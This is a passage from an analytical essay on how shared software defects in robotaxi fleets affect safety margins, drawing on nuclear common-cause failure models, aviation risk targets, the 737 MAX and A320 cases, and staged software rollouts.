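An update can also put a new defect into every copy. Waymo's school-bus defect appeared with a routine software release, and CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers by sending them a new file.

Occasional new defects don't defeat the objection if their triggers are scattered. Suppose each repair has a 10 percent chance of introducing another defect that does as much harm as the first, and repairing that one carries the same risk. The expected number of defects is

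1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11,

so the million-vehicle fleet would have about 226 incidents instead of 203. Even if half of all repairs introduced another defect, the total would only double to 406, still far below the 3,650 a year with no repair.

An update that fails everywhere at once is much more dangerous, because the formula no longer applies and all N vehicles can fail before anyone reacts. This limits how much a company should hurry. Suppose skipping some tests would finish the repair ten days earlier and prevent 100 incidents in the fleet of a million. If those tests would have caught a fault that makes every vehicle fail, skipping them could cause a million incidents. If each failure is as harmful as one of the original incidents, skipping the tests does more harm than good if it adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of that outcome.

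That threshold is r multiplied by the number of days saved, so it doesn't depend on fleet size. A company with 4,000 vehicles would prevent only 0.4 incidents by hurrying, but it would also have only 4,000 vehicles that could fail. For a more common or more harmful defect, a company can justify a greater risk to release the repair sooner, unless it can restrict the vehicles while it finishes testing.

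## Sizing a safety margin with common-cause failure models

A regulator who wants a stricter error rate has to choose a safety margin based on how often shared causes produce failures, how many copies fail each time, and how much worse one large event is than the same losses spread out. Nuclear engineers have modelled the frequency and size of such events since the 1970s, because reactors rely on backup equipment that a single cause can disable. They built their models for a few pumps or valves in one plant, so applying them to a fleet requires care.

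### The beta-factor model

An influential 1975 study of reactor safety tried to put numbers on common-mode failures. Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the validity of its procedure "extremely weak", according to Stott, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*. At about the same time, the engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, which is still the simplest. It splits a component's failure probability Q into two parts:

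Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

The beta-factor model splits a component's failure probability, Q, into two parts. The first, (1 − β)Q, comes from causes that affect only that component, and the second, βQ, comes from causes it shares with the rest of its group. The model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group.

Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one of them. Each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and β is 1 percent. The probability that both fail is

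((1 − β)Q)² + βQ ≈ 0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011.

If the pumps failed independently, the probability of losing both would be one in a million, so even this small β makes that loss eleven times as likely. A third pump would hardly help, because βQ stays the same however many pumps there are.

Engineers estimate β, the fraction of component failures that have a shared cause, from failure records if they have good ones, and otherwise from a checklist on which experts score the system. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, found 20 versions of the model, whose checklists cover 39 factors, such as the distance between components, differences in their designs and staff training. The review also found that the original model is too pessimistic for groups of more than two components, because it ignores causes that disable only part of a group.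 Companies often start with a checklist and switch to data when they have some, partly because a less pessimistic estimate means fewer safety requirements to pay for.

### The alpha-factor model

The alpha-factor model allows for partial failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it in its own risk models, as NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) explains. For a group of m components, α_k is the probability that a failure event disables exactly k of them. Engineers estimate it by counting events:

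α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + ... + n_m),

where n_k is the number of recorded events that disabled k components. If 100 events in groups of three pumps include 97 that disabled one pump, two that disabled two and one that disabled all three, the alpha factors are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01.

The probability that k particular components fail together is then

Q_k = α_k Q / C(m − 1, k − 1).

C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of k components that include a given component. Each of the three pumps can fail together with either of the other two, so Q₂ is 0.02Q/2, or 0.01Q.

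For typical values, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, give an example from American nuclear plants. When a motor-driven pump in a group of two fails to start, the probability that the other fails too from the same cause is about 1.1 percent. It varies with the cause:

| Cause of the failure | α₂ |
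|---|---|
| All causes | 0.011 |
| Design, manufacturing or installation | 0.015 |
| Human action or procedures | 0.019 |
| Environment | 0.035 |

The formula for Q_k applies when staff test the pumps in turn, in which case β for two pumps equals α₂, or 1.1 percent. If staff test both pumps at the same time, the corresponding formula counts failed pumps instead of events, and the same records give a β of 2.1 percent. Stott and colleagues, who work on spacecraft, analyse this difference because it affects anyone who borrows nuclear figures for another field.

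Even the nuclear industry is running short of data on common-cause failures. Ma and colleagues count about 33 common-cause events a year in American plants from 1997 to 2001, but only about three a year from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety but makes the model parameters harder to estimate. For one type of turbine-driven pump, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) used 15 years of records with no common-cause events and almost no failures of any kind, so the estimates stayed at or near the prior, the starting assumption.

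### From backup pumps to a fleet

A shared cause is dangerous in a plant because it disables equipment and its backup together. Robotaxis don't back each other up, so in a fleet a shared cause instead increases the number of vehicles that fail together.

If each of 4,000 cars fails once every ten years on average, the fleet averages 400 failures a year. With a β of 1 percent, an average of 396 of those are independent and four come from shared causes. The total is 400 whatever β is, whereas in the plant a β of 1 percent made the dangerous outcome eleven times as likely.

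β changes the distribution of failures in the fleet. The beta-factor model assumes that every shared cause disables all 4,000 cars, which would have to happen once in 1,000 years to average four failures a year. A cause that disables 40 cars once every ten years has the same average and the same β, but it is a very different risk for a regulator.

The alpha-factor model can distinguish them, but it needs a separate factor for every possible number of failed cars. A fleet of 4,000 would need 4,000 factors, nearly all of them for event sizes that have never occurred. The NRC already considers its models impractical for much smaller groups, those formed by combining similar parts from different systems of one reactor.

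It is also doubtful that the nuclear values apply to a fleet. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10 percent involved similar components in more than one reactor unit. Until better estimates are available, it tells analysts to multiply the usual factors by 0.1 when they model failures across units. Pumps in separate units may have different maintenance and surroundings, which makes them less likely to fail together. Cars in Phoenix and Atlanta also have different surroundings, but they run identical code.

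### The binomial failure rate model

The binomial failure rate model suits fleets better. Instead of listing every possible size of event, it describes shocks that hit the whole group and may disable any of its members. Kvam (1993), in *Computational problems with binomial failure rate model and incomplete common cause failure*, sets out a version with four parameters, which have natural counterparts in a fleet:

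| Parameter | In a plant | In a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| λ | How often one pump fails by itself | How often one car fails by itself |
| μ | How often a shock hits the group | How often a wide trigger or a defective update arrives |
| p | The chance that a shock disables a given pump | The chance that a given car fails because of it |
| ω | How often a shock disables every pump | How often a fault disables every car |

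Shocks of the ordinary kind disable exactly k of N copies at a rate of

μ × C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k).

The average shock disables Np copies. Each copy fails at a total rate of λ + μp + ω, so the share of failures due to shared causes is

β = (μp + ω) / (λ + μp + ω).

In the 4,000-car example, a shock that disables 40 cars once every ten years corresponds to μ = 0.1 per year and p = 0.01. A fault that disables all the cars once every 1,000 years corresponds to ω = 0.001 per year. Both give a β of 1 percent, but the model represents the frequency and size of the events separately.

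Another advantage is that the parameters can stay the same when the fleet grows. Kvam argues, against some earlier authors, that it is realistic to treat the shock rate and the chance of failure as independent of group size. If the fleet doubles to 8,000 cars, the average shock disables 80 cars instead of 40, and shocks arrive just as often. That assumption would be wrong for deliberate attacks, because a larger fleet might attract more of them.

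The model can also describe scattered triggers. The shock is then the release of a defective version, and p is the chance that a given car fails before the company repairs or restricts it. In the earlier example, a million vehicles had 203 incidents before the repair was complete, so p was about 0.0002. A faster repair would have lowered p without changing μ.

The General Multiple Failure Rate Model, preferred in a report for Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, gives each size of event its own rate. This is reasonable for four pumps, but for a large fleet it has the same drawback as the alpha-factor model.

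### What happened with 96 control rods

The binomial model also has problems. Atwood (1980) illustrated them in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* with records from eight American reactors. Each reactor had 177 or 185 control rods, which operators insert into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. Control rods form much larger groups than pumps usually do, so they are a better comparison for a fleet.

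Atwood first counted only failures serious enough to affect safety. There were two such events in about 24 reactor-years. A single rod failed in one, and three rods failed together in the other. The best estimate of p was 0.012, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0004 to 0.048. The best estimate of the shock rate was one every 15 years, but the interval ran from about one every 1,900 years to one a day.

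The interval is so wide because nobody notices a shock that disables nothing. One observed event could mean that shocks are rare and disable several rods, or that they are very common and almost never disable any. Shocks are easier to notice in a large fleet, provided p is not too small. A shock with p = 0.1 has a 73 percent chance of leaving all three pumps in a group working, but a shock with p = 0.001 has only a 2 percent chance of leaving all 4,000 cars in a fleet working.

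With less serious incidents included, the records contained four multiple failures, of 2, 2, 3 and 96 rods. One report suggested that oil had leaked past 96 independent piston seals, but Atwood did not believe such a coincidence. Fitting a single value of p to all four events gives about 0.146, or about 26 rods per shock, which is not close to any of the events. Atwood calculated that the chance of such uneven numbers under one binomial model was less than 1 in 10⁴⁸.

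Fitting the data requires at least two kinds of shock, each with its own p. Adding shocks that disable every rod would not fix the problem, because the largest event disabled only about half of them. A fleet model probably also needs at least two kinds, since a closed freeway lane stops a few cars and a failed network may stop hundreds.

### A formula for the margin

To turn these models into a margin, a regulator must also decide how bad a large event is. Let L be the fleet's expected losses per year, and suppose a share b of them comes from shared-cause events with n losses each. If every failure does the same harm, b equals β. The fleet averages (1 − b)L separate losses and bL/n shared-cause events a year.

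Now give an event with n losses a weight of n^a, where an a above 1 expresses an aversion to large events. The weighted total is

(1 − b)L + (bL/n) × n^a = L × [(1 − b) + b × n^(a − 1)].

If human losses are all separate, their weighted total is simply the human benchmark. The fleet matches it when its expected losses are lower by the factor in square brackets, so the margin is

M = (1 − b) + b × n^(a − 1).

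On expected harm alone, a is 1 and so is M, whatever b and n are. A regulator who cares only about the total therefore has no reason to demand fewer errors from machines than from people. For higher values of a, the margin can be almost anything. If a tenth of the losses come from shared causes, it is:

| Losses per shared event | a = 1.2 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
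| 100 | 1.15 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 100.9 |

With a mild aversion to large events, the margin is close to 1. At a = 2, 100 deaths in one event count as much as 10,000 separate deaths, and the margin is about 11. The choice of a is a value judgment, and most of the studies that asked people to choose between such risks found no aversion to large events.

Human losses also cluster to some extent, so their weighted total is above the benchmark and the margin is lower. To account for this, the regulator should divide M by the same expression calculated for people. If human errors were as concentrated as the fleet's, the margin would be 1 for any value of a.

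The formula assumes that all shared events are the same size. If their sizes vary, n^(a − 1) becomes the average of n^a divided by the average of n. For a = 2 and four events of 2, 2, 3 and 96 losses, this is about 90, although the average size is about 26. With b = 0.1, the margin is 9.9 instead of the 3.5 that the average size would give. The margin therefore depends most on the largest events, which have the least data.

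### Why the same margin for every error is wasteful

M is the right margin only if engineers reduce separate and shared losses in the same proportion. Suppose a fleet starts with the same expected losses as human drivers, 100 a year. Ninety of the fleet's losses are separate, and the other ten come from events that cause 100 losses each and happen once in ten years on average. At a = 2, the fleet's weighted total is 90 + 0.1 × 100² = 1,090, and the human total is 100.

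| Change | Expected losses per year | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,090 |
| Eliminate every separate loss | 10 | 1,000 |
| Make every kind of loss 10.9 times rarer | 9.2 | 100 |
| Make shared events 100 times rarer | 90.1 | 100 |
| Make shared events ten times smaller | 91 | 100 |

A fleet with no separate losses still fails the test by a factor of ten. Cutting the shared events to a tenth of their size is enough to pass, although it lowers the average loss by only 9 percent. Even a regulator with a strong aversion to large events would therefore do better to limit their size or frequency than to require a margin of 11 for all errors. Reducing ordinary crashes would still be worthwhile for its own sake.

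Capping the probability of a very bad year leads to a similar result without choosing a value for a. Suppose the regulator allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of 500 or more crashes. Fleet B has a 1 percent yearly chance of about 1,000 crashes, ten times the limit, so its engineers have to make the defect ten times rarer. If the fleet also averages 90 independent crashes a year, those don't need to be reduced. The fleet's average falls from 100 crashes a year to 91, a margin of only 1.1 if it started level with human drivers.

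The engineers could instead leave the defect as common as before and reduce the share of vehicles that crash because of it from 10 percent to about 3.8 percent. A year with the defect would then have about 470 crashes on average, 380 from the defect and 90 independent ones. Fewer than one in ten such years would reach 500 crashes, which keeps the overall chance of reaching 500 below 1 in 1,000 a year. But a cap alone would also permit a fleet with about 430 independent crashes a year, more than four times the human benchmark in this example, so the regulator would have to apply both tests.

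### Proposed factors of 5, 10 and 100

Published proposals for a margin mostly have other grounds. Koopman argues for making automated vehicles about ten times safer than human drivers, and possibly for aiming at a hundred. He has several reasons:

- Human crash rates vary with the place, the road, the vehicle and the driver, so the benchmark itself is uncertain.
- People want a car that drives better than they think they drive, and they overestimate their own driving.
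- The news media give more attention to crashes of automated vehicles, so each one does more damage to public trust.
- A lawsuit over a product defect could cover a whole fleet and cost far more than a case against one driver.
- A company cannot know before deployment how safe its vehicles will be, especially as regards deaths.

The factor of 100 is a design target. Koopman expects that optimistic predictions and bad luck could easily use up a factor of ten, leaving vehicles ten times safer than human drivers in practice. If a company aims only to match human drivers and its prediction could be wrong by a factor of ten, its cars could turn out ten times more dangerous.

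Only the point about lawsuits depends on a shared defect, and it concerns the manufacturer's money. The other reasons would apply even if every car had different software. A margin for uncertainty should also shrink as evidence accumulates. Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes are enough to estimate its past injury rate to within about 15 percent, but that estimate is little help in predicting the effects of a new software version or a trigger that has not occurred yet.

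According to Koopman and Widen, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that people might tolerate automated vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that a broadly acceptable risk would be a hundred times lower. These figures describe public acceptance, which may reflect concern about shared defects or simply a dislike of being at the mercy of a machine. Koopman and Widen also cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves that popularised a much lower threshold, which was to deploy the cars once they are 10 percent better than human drivers.

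A margin of four or five is also about as large as the variation within the human benchmark. Koopman and Widen point out that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. A company could therefore seem to have a margin of five just by choosing the wrong roads for its comparison. They note that a margin of ten or more would make such details less important, but might demand more safety than necessary.

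The formula shows what someone would have to believe to justify these factors by shared defects alone. If a tenth of the losses come from shared causes, each shared event would need to cause this many losses:

| Margin | a = 1.2 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 116 million | 1,681 | 41 |
| 10 | 6.2 billion | 8,281 | 91 |
| 100 | About 10¹⁵ | 982,000 | 991 |

A margin of ten would require events that harm most of the people on Earth at a = 1.2, but only events with 91 losses at a = 2. Shared defects can therefore justify a margin of ten only for someone who is strongly averse to large events or expects them to cause most losses.

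Waymo reports that its cars have about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. That is more than the factor Liu and colleagues found tolerable but less than Koopman's factor of ten. Under the formula, with a = 2 and shared events that each involve 100 injury crashes, this factor would be just enough if such events accounted for about 5 percent of the fleet's expected injury crashes.

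### What nobody has measured

Nobody knows whether the real share is above or below 5 percent. The available accounts of Waymo's recalls mention no injuries, so the observed share is close to zero. But suppose that events that each cause 100 injury crashes arrive at a steady rate per mile. If three were expected over the distance Waymo has driven, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Three such events would have added 300 injury crashes to the 180 that occurred, so b could be as high as 62 percent. With a = 2, a record with no such events is compatible with any margin from 1 to about 63.

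The shock rate μ is just as uncertain. A company could count its defective updates, but not the hidden defects that nothing has triggered yet. Each major change to the software or the services behind it may also change the rate, so a fleet may never have the 15 years of comparable records that nuclear engineers use.

There is slightly more evidence about p. The Wuhan stoppage suggests a value of about 0.1 for that one event. Waymo's published figures don't give a value for the San Francisco power cut or the construction-zone errors. Companies could calculate p for past incidents from their own logs, and regulators could require them to publish the results.

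Ma and colleagues report that American nuclear researchers are still studying how to estimate common-cause parameters for digital control systems. They distinguish a fault in redundant copies of software from the failure of one digital system that many components depend on, and they recommend modelling the second explicitly instead of including it in a general factor. For a robotaxi company, that would mean calculating how many cars stop when the remote assistance centre or the mobile network fails. The company can test this without waiting for an accident.

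## Safety targets set for a whole fleet

A limit on crashes per mile stays the same when a company doubles its fleet. A regulator can instead limit the total number of serious failures across the fleet, so that each copy of the system has to become safer as the fleet grows. Civil aviation has used such targets for decades, and in two recent cases regulators applied fleet-wide reasoning after finding a defect in a large fleet.

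### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, requires any failure condition that would kill several people to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a state such as the total loss of pitch control, whatever caused it. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. Less severe conditions may be more frequent:

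| Possible effect | Term | Expected in service | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | Several times across a number of aircraft | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | A few times across all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Never | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

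The figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators' work on Concorde, which began in the 1960s. They reasoned in three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10 percent of them were due to the design of the aircraft's systems, so a new aircraft should have fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 system failures that would be catastrophic. If each gets an equal share, none may occur more than once in a billion hours.

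All three inputs were rough estimates or assumptions. The FAA has kept the resulting figure because aircraft designed with it, along with other safeguards, have been acceptably safe. The agency doesn't treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate.

For a large fleet, the verbal definition is stricter than the number. Suppose 4,800 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 432 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit has a 35 percent chance of occurring at least once in that time, which is too likely to count as "never". If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about 43 catastrophes. The FAA therefore doesn't accept the number alone if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

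The numerical target also does little to limit shared defects in software. Exhaustive testing of a complex system is impossible or impractical, so the FAA accepts development assurance, a process of specifying, checking and testing that is more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. This process makes serious errors less likely, but it doesn't measure how many remain. With few exceptions, the FAA also forbids designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely.

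### A million cars for a thousand days

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Koopman and the engineer Michael Wagner apply similar reasoning to roads. They imagine a million vehicles that each drive for an hour a day, with a target of one catastrophic computing failure every 1,000 days. The required time between failures is

1,000,000 vehicles × 1 hour a day × 1,000 days = 1,000,000,000 hours,

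the same as the aviation figure. An individual vehicle would have such a failure about once in 2.7 million years.

The required time between failures depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day needs only 40 million hours of driving between failures to meet the same target, so the target allows each hour to be 25 times as dangerous.

If the million vehicles average 30 mph, they cover 30 billion miles in 1,000 days. At the 2019 US death rate for human driving, about 330 people would die over that distance. If the one computing failure permitted by the target kills one person, computing failures would cause about 1/330 as many deaths as human driving. The target does not limit crashes from other causes.

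No company could prove by driving that its software meets this target before releasing it. To be 95 percent confident, it would need about three billion hours of driving without a failure, which would take even the million vehicles more than eight years. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come to about 14 million hours at an average of 20 mph.

### The forecast for the 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high and a program called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. Every MAX had MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, so the whole fleet shared the defect, but it would be triggered on individual planes at different times, as their own sensors failed.

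The FAA estimates the risk from a known defect with a standard method. In the version that the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes,

fleet risk = expected occurrences × probability that an occurrence ends in disaster × severity.

The FAA adds up the occurrences over the fleet's remaining life, including aircraft not yet built. In December 2018 it applied the method to the MAX, assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated wrongly. It forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing did not change the software, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. That is a crash about every two years over the 30-year fleet life that the committee gives, or about every three years over the roughly 45 years that Good Morning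 America gives.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying. It had already issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, and it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs over the next few months, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, raising the death toll from the two accidents to 346, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

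The decision to keep flying is easier to understand given the risk over the seven months before the expected fix. Fifteen crashes in 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months add up to some 230 aircraft-years, so on the FAA's own figures the chance of another crash before July was only about 2 percent. A lifetime forecast can show that a defect needs fixing, but it doesn't settle whether the aircraft may fly in the meantime. The FAA's method includes separate calculations for the next 90 days and for the period until the repair is complete. It has no numerical threshold for grounding a fleet, a decision that only the head of the agency can make.

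However, the 2 percent depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If ten in 100 had failed, the forecast would have been more than 150 crashes, and the chance of a crash before July about 20 percent. There was already reason to doubt the assumption, because in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA.

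The Lion Air crash was evidence against the forecast. Regulators had certified the MAX only 20 months earlier, and about 240 were in service at the time of the crash, so the fleet had flown for at most 400 aircraft-years. At the forecast rate, the chance of any crash by then was no more than about 4 percent. The FAA could reasonably expect its directive to lower the risk, but the crash rate so far was at least 24 times the forecast. In February 2019 the agency's head of aviation safety still described the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

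Certification also depends on pilots. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors, so an analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive. A calculated risk of one in a billion can therefore rest on an unquantified assumption. Boeing officials told a pilots' union that MCAS was not a single point of failure because the trained pilot was part of the system.

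The National Academies later found that the FAA didn't fully account for uncertainty when it compared its results with risk thresholds and recommended a documented procedure for doing so. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 assessment with the Academies' committee, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### The A320 update of November 2025

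On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320-family aircraft pitched down without pilot command. It diverted to Tampa with 15 reported injuries, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). Kammel and Philip's *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (2025) reports that the incident revealed that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the elevator aileron computer, which controls pitch and roll. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* describes the danger as uncommanded elevator movements that could exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

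Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November that about 6,000 aircraft might be affected, more than half of the global A320 fleet. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, the European regulator ordered airlines to ground any affected aircraft that did not have a serviceable computer by its first flight on 30 November. Most aircraft needed only a simple update in the cockpit, but about 1,000 older ones needed separate treatment. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were waiting by 1 December, so airlines had dealt with more than 98 percent of the affected aircraft in three days.

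One incident could justify such a response because the fleet is so large. If each of the 6,000 aircraft flies eight hours a day, the fleet takes about 57 years to fly a billion hours. A failure at the aviation limit would occur about once in that time, so even one event that could have ended in disaster is strong evidence that the true rate is higher. Strong solar radiation can also reach many aircraft in the same hours, so in principle it could have triggered the defect in many of them.

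After an incident in which nobody died, the regulators acted much more strictly than the FAA had with the MAX. But their decision was easier, because Airbus had a remedy ready and most aircraft lost little flying time. Grounding the MAX in December 2018 would have kept it out of service until Boeing redesigned MCAS. The A320 fleet also flew for 29 days between the incident and the alert, or about 1.4 million hours at the same eight hours a day per aircraft.

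### Why a fixed limit penalises growth

A fleet's benefits also grow with its size. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, a larger fleet prevents more crashes, and a fixed limit on the fleet's total crashes could stop the fleet from growing.

Suppose a regulator allows a fleet 100 injury crashes a year. At Waymo's published rate of 0.67 per million miles, the fleet could drive about 149 million miles. Local human drivers would have about 560 injury crashes over that distance, so the fleet would prevent about 460. If the fleet grew tenfold with the same software, it would have 1,000 injury crashes and prevent about 4,600, but the company would exceed the limit unless it also cut its crash rate tenfold. If the fleet stayed small, there would be about 4,200 more injury crashes a year than if it grew.

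This objection is correct for independent errors. A fleet ten times larger has ten times as many separate crashes, but it puts no passenger or pedestrian in more danger than the human drivers it replaces. For these errors, a limit per mile makes more sense than a limit for the whole fleet.

Boeing combines the two kinds of limit in internal guidelines that appear in a hearing record of the House Transportation Committee (2020). A possible catastrophe is a safety issue if its probability is above one in 10 million, whatever the size of the fleet. Between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it is a safety issue unless the chance of a catastrophe in the fleet's remaining life is below 10 percent. If the probabilities are per flight hour, the guidelines work out as follows:

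| Remaining flight hours of the fleet | Highest rate that passes | Chance of a catastrophe at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 in a billion | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 63% |

The guidelines give small fleets some leeway but cap the risk to protect the people who fly in them. They don't require very large fleets to reduce the risk below one in a billion, so the target stops getting stricter at about 100 million hours. The FAA similarly calculates the risk to individuals as well as to the fleet, because a defect in a few aircraft can be very dangerous for their passengers while adding little to the fleet's total risk.

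### When the event grows with the fleet

When vehicles share a defect and its trigger reaches vehicles across the fleet, a larger fleet has larger failure events but not more of them, as in the binomial failure rate model. For example, a faulty update that disables a tenth of the vehicles stops 400 in a fleet of 4,000 and 100,000 in a fleet of a million.

If only expected losses count, this does not affect the objection. A fleet ten times as large has ten times the expected crashes from the defect and ten times the benefits. A stricter limit for larger fleets is justified only if a large event does disproportionate harm.

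Hospital capacity is one such reason. In the earlier example, a city's hospitals can promptly treat 50 serious injuries a day, and 5 percent of patients die if treated promptly and 15 percent if they have to wait. Suppose a faulty update seriously injures one person for every 100 vehicles in the city. With 1,000 vehicles, ten people are injured and 0.5 die on average. With 20,000 vehicles, 200 are injured, 150 of them have to wait, and 25 die on average. A fleet 20 times larger therefore causes 50 times as many deaths.

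A regulator who is averse to large events has a similar reason at every size. Suppose each vehicle drives 10,000 miles a year and, at Waymo's published rates, prevents about 0.031 injury crashes. The fleet also has a 1 percent chance each year of a defect that crashes 10 percent of its vehicles. If an event with n crashes has the weight n^a, as in the margin formula, the benefits grow in proportion to the fleet and the weighted harm grows faster. They are equal at these sizes:

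| Aversion to large events | Fleet size at which weighted harm equals benefits |
|---|---|
| None (a = 1) | Never; benefits are always 31 times the harm |
| a = 1.2 | About 290 million vehicles |
| a = 1.5 | About 9,600 vehicles |
| a = 2 | About 310 vehicles |

The objection is weaker for shared defects. How much weaker depends on a value judgment, unless the event overwhelms a service such as a hospital. The objection still mostly holds when the triggers are scattered. For example, the MCAS defect brought down one aircraft at a time, and it would probably have been discovered sooner in a larger fleet.

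Fleet-wide limits also depend on what counts as one fleet. The FAA assesses each aircraft type separately, so ten types together have ten times the allowance of a single type flying the same flights. This difference is arbitrary for independent errors but reasonable for shared defects, because a defect in one type may not be present in the other nine.

A regulator can mostly avoid penalizing fleet growth by applying the earlier cap (at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of 500 or more crashes) only to crashes that share a single cause. A fleet of 4,000 vehicles with the defect above would have 400 crashes when the defect occurred, and would pass. A fleet of 40,000 would have 4,000 crashes and fail until the company made the defect rarer or limited how many vehicles it affected. Other crashes would be subject only to a per-mile limit, so their number could grow with the fleet.

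## Staged rollouts, geofences and fleet-size caps

In the earlier example, making shared events ten times smaller satisfied even a regulator strongly averse to large events, although it lowered the average loss by only 9 percent. Limits on exposure can shrink shared events before anyone knows what the defect is. If only 100 vehicles run a new program, at most 100 can fail because of it, though each vehicle is as likely to fail as before.

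### How a staged release works

A company with a million vehicles might release a new version of its software like this:

1. It installs the version on a first group of 1,000 vehicles, spread over the cities and road types where the fleet drives.
2. For ten days it compares them with vehicles that still run the old version in the same places, so that a snowstorm doesn't look like a software fault.
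3. It follows a stopping rule that it wrote down beforehand, such as halting after one serious crash or four minor incidents.
4. If the group stays below those limits, the company enlarges it to 10,000 vehicles for ten days, then to 100,000 for ten days, and then to the whole fleet.
5. If the group reaches a limit, the company puts the old version back on every vehicle in it. Engineers call this a rollback.

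Choosing the stopping rule is difficult. Suppose a rollout stage puts the new version on 1,000 vehicles for ten days, and the same number of vehicles with the old version would average one minor incident in that time. Halting at the first incident would reject 63 percent of new versions that are as good as the old one. Halting at the fourth would reject only 2 percent of them, but would let through 86 percent of versions that have incidents twice as often.

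Engineers can notice more by looking at the kind of mistake a vehicle made, because a single mistake that the old version never made may be reason enough to stop a rollout. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the example of a safety monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. Over 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses two hazards. A log that records only the number of failures would be the same if the monitor had missed four hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that such data can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously. Detailed records also have gaps. If a car brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to simulate what it would have done otherwise to learn whether it needed to brake.

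A rollback brings back any faults that the new version had corrected. It also works only if the machines can still receive software, and many of the computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed in 2024 could not.

### Which defects the stages catch

If each vehicle meets a defect's trigger at a rate of r per day, the chance of seeing at least one failure in E vehicle-days is

1 − e^(−rE).

This reaches 95 percent when rE is about 3, so the company needs about 3/r vehicle-days.

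| Trigger rate per vehicle-day | Vehicle-days needed | With 100 vehicles | With 1,000 vehicles | With 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years | 300 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 820 years | 82 years | 8 years |

The staged release above lasts 30 days before the version reaches the whole fleet. By the end of each stage, the chance of having seen a defect at least once is:

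| Stage | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vehicles for 10 days | Over 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 vehicles for 10 days | Over 99.9% | 67% | 1% |
| 100,000 vehicles for 10 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 11% |

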